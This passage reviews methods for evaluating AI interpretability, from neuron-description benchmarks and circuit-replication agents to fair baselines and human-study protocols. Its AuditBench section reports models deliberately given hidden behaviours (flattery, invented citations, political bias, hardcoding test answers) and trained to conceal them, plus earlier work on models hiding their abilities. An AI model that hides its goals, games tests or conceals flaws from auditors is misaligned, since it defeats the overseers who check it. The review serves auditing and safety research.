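| Linear Explanations | Picks the concept that best fits the neuron's full range of activity | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches the neuron to concepts using a model of images and text | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | A language-model agent runs experiments with images | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
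| INVERT | Matches the neuron to the labels of the image collection | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models summarize the most activating images | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

The two methods that use language models to write descriptions, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better overall than simpler matching. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most and so produce descriptions that are too specific. Their descriptions also varied more in quality from neuron to neuron. The researchers think such methods might do better on sparse autoencoder features, which tend to have a single meaning.

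Linear Explanations' first-place ranking is less secure. Two of the researchers had invented the method, and the version they tested uses the same image model that helped select the images and weight the ratings in the second analysis. In the first analysis, its lead over the next-best method on each network was only slightly larger than the standard error. Every method scored far below 1, partly because a single concept can't cover a neuron that responds to several things.

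### Finding the odd one out

A feature may be clear to people even if nobody can describe it in a sentence. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore tested features without written descriptions. An evaluator sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. In the four passages, the words that activate the feature are highlighted, and in the other one, random words are highlighted.

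Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 78% when the passages activated the feature most strongly. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order (a correlation of 0.85), so a model could probably do most of this testing. A faster method, which compared numerical summaries of the passages, produced scores that correlated much less with the human scores (0.48).

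The human scores may be high because the raters were specialists who had designed the test. They also saw some features more than once, so they could learn from earlier examples. And a rough idea of a feature is often enough to find the odd one out. If four passages are about contracts and one is about cooking, a rater will choose the cooking passage whether she thinks the feature means "contracts" or "law". The test shows that the passages have something recognisable in common, but not that the rater could say exactly what the pattern covers.

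### What these tests leave out

Both kinds of test measure when a feature is active, but not what it does to the network's output. A dashboard light may come on whenever a car's engine runs, but removing the bulb won't stop the engine. To find out what a feature does, researchers have to change its activity and check whether the description predicts the result. Paulo and Belrose report that a stricter test in their earlier work, which replaced a network's real feature activity with activity predicted from descriptions, gave mostly negative results.

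A description can also fit the data that produced it and fail elsewhere, as the compressed networks did on unfamiliar brackets. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation program whose training texts mention only male doctors. A neuron that is active for every doctor might represent the profession or the gender, and a researcher can't tell which from those texts. The difference matters when checking the program for bias, since if the neuron represents the profession, the program may be choosing masculine words because the person is a doctor. To find out, the researcher needs texts about female doctors and men in other jobs.

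Lee and colleagues also give a real example. Researchers studied a language model's activity in chats and found a feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature didn't carry over when the model processed ordinary web pages.

### Repeating published circuit analyses

Explaining a whole circuit takes more work, because a researcher has to form hypotheses about each component and design experiments to test them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this work using the language model Claude Opus 4.1. They tested it on six circuits that human researchers had already explained. One of these circuits completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with the right name, in this case "Ann".

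The agent received the list of components in each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It could see which earlier words a component drew on, what the network would predict if it stopped partway, and how the output changed when activity from a different sentence replaced the component's own. It used these tools an average of 14 times per component. The system then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 matched its explanations to the published ones.

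The agent's explanations often agreed with the published ones, though rarely perfectly. But so did those of a simpler system, which gave the same language model a fixed set of experimental results and had it explain each component in one attempt. Letting the agent design its own experiments gave it no consistent advantage.

Haklay and colleagues found several reasons not to rely on this kind of agreement. One is that the published explanation may be doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but across 150 new passages, it attended most to that word only 42% of the time. An agent that rejected the published description would lose marks even though its answer may be better.

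A language model may have already read the published answer. When asked directly, Claude could list the components of the sentence-completion circuit and their roles without running any experiments. For another circuit, it could guess a mechanism close to the published one. Guessing is easier because GPT-5 only had to match each explanation to one of two to seven published descriptions.

To test whether the agent was using its evidence on the sentence-completion circuit, the researchers mixed the experimental results with random noise. Accuracy changed little at first but fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. But the test can't show how much memory contributed at lower noise levels, where the agent may have relied on it or recognised the pattern through the noise.

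As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues tested groupings by swapping the internal weights of two components. If the components do the same job, the network's output should barely change, so the size of the change serves as a distance between them. For each component, let *a* be its average distance from the rest of its group and *b* its average distance from the nearest other group. The score is

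(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means that components are much more interchangeable within groups than between them. On five circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The agent did better than chance but usually worse than the human researchers.

This test doesn't need a published answer, but it measures only how the components are grouped. An agent that grouped them perfectly would get the same score even if it described every group wrongly. The published groupings also scored well below 1, so even the experts' groups contain components that are only partly interchangeable.

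### The case for fair baselines

A correct explanation of a circuit may still have no practical use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists increasingly demanding ways to test an explanation. Researchers can use it to predict a component's activity, to anticipate unusual failures, or to build a replacement part by hand and see whether the network still works. They can also use it to achieve a practical goal, such as removing a harmful behaviour.

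For Sharkey and colleagues, the highest standard is that an explanation helps achieve a practical goal better than other methods can, on realistic tasks not chosen to suit the method. Suppose a researcher finds a feature for rudeness and makes a chatbot politer by suppressing it. The explanation then has some practical value, but it offers no advantage if adding "be polite" to the chatbot's instructions works just as well. A researcher who tried ten behaviours and reported only rudeness would also mislead readers about how often the method works.

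Sharkey and colleagues warn that without competitive tests, researchers may favour methods that work only on simple tasks and in the best case. When such tests have been run, interpretability methods have not been consistently useful. Sharkey and colleagues see more promise in using these methods for goals that are hard to reach any other way, such as teaching grandmasters new ideas from AlphaZero.

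Barez and colleagues similarly complain that researchers often report carefully chosen examples and leave out failures, and that many papers lack an obvious comparison, such as with random patterns of activity.

### Looking for planted flaws

Searching a language model for hidden behaviour is a more realistic task, and researchers can score it if they plant the behaviour themselves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such experiments from 2025. In one, three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. In the other, chatting with the models was not enough to identify the ones that hid their abilities. These experiments are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

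Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. For example, one copy flattered its users, another invented citations about AI safety, and a third subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. Of the four copies with each behaviour, two learned it from sample conversations and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the copies not to reveal their behaviour when asked. The milder version of this training had them imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalised answers that did.

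The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best results came from tools that needed no access to the model's internals:

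| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Have the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

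The helper model wrote many varied prompts at once, while the investigator on its own often failed to use a tool or used it badly. These tools also used a second model's work, so comparing them with chat alone doesn't hold effort equal.

Five of the tools used the model's internals. They included a sparse autoencoder and a language model trained to describe another model's activity in words. The table compares their average success rate with that of chat alone.

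| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to reveal it | Difference from chat alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The models in the first row were the easiest to investigate, with an average success rate of 51.3% across all tools, and those in the last row were the hardest, at 22.2%. Interpretability tools helped with the easiest models but slightly reduced success with the hardest, where no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

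Results varied widely between the tools. The honesty tool did 11 points worse than chat in the easiest cases, so the other four must have averaged about 11 points better than chat there. The researchers had also refined their tools on 12 models, all with the milder training. At least one of these models seems to have been in the final test, so some of the advantage in the easier cases may come from this tuning.

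One model was sceptical of AI regulation but showed it only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator could ask about those topics. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools that combined prompting with a helper model, so it didn't need to look inside the model it was testing.

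In another case, the sparse autoencoder found relevant features, but the investigator didn't work out what to test from them. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. Its active features included one for the format of programming-competition problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools gave false leads. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its limited time investigating those faults.

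Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools well, and Haiku 4.5 is weaker than the strongest current models. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training leaves clear traces in a network. They cite an experiment in which an agent compared a model's activity before and after training. That agent identified the training's subject significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A flaw that arose gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace.

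### What small systems can show

Results from tiny networks may still be useful even if methods often fail on realistic tasks. The usual argument is that biologists learned a great deal from fruit flies and mice, then applied it to other animals. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a few well-studied networks could play the same role, because researchers could check one another's findings and share tools. In a very small network, researchers can set the weights by hand, so they know the correct explanation in advance and can see whether a method finds it.

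Studying small networks can also show researchers that their expectations were wrong. One network learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It represented the numbers as waves and combined those, rather than carrying digits as a person might. Researchers understood this only after examining the network's internals, and it would have been much harder to find in a large language model.

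The circuit that continues repeated sequences is the best example of a finding that carried over from small networks to larger ones. Researchers worked it out in a two-layer network. Larger networks use a more complicated version, but Barez and colleagues report that the core principle is the same. One success does not show how often such findings carry over. Sharkey and colleagues warn that focusing on toy networks may encourage methods that fail in the settings that matter for safety.

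Small systems are therefore better for ruling methods out than for approving them. If a method can't recover the mechanism of a hand-built network, there is little reason to trust it on a larger one. A method that succeeds still needs a harder test. That test should cover several levels of difficulty, because a researcher who had studied only the easiest group of planted-flaw models would have concluded that interpretability tools help.

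### A protocol for human tests

Most of the recent tests use AI agents as the audience. Barez and colleagues propose four tasks to find out whether explanations of a network's internals help people:

- Prediction: people see explanations of a network's components and predict its behaviour on new inputs.
- Identification: people see outputs with errors and look for the cause, while researchers record their accuracy and time.
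- Intervention: people propose repairs based on the explanation, and researchers measure how often the repairs work.
- Agreement: several people describe the same component, and researchers compare their descriptions with one another and with a machine's.

For prediction and repair, the measure is how much better people do with the explanation than without it. Agreement uses a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

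*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often two people agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of components and would agree on 50% by chance, *κ* is 0.6. But high agreement doesn't make a description correct, because the same examples can mislead both people.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that human studies are expensive and that differences in expertise can distort the results. Comparing people who have an explanation with people who have none is also a weak test. When the task is to find a hidden flaw, it is more useful to compare people who have the explanation with people who spend the same amount of time questioning the model.
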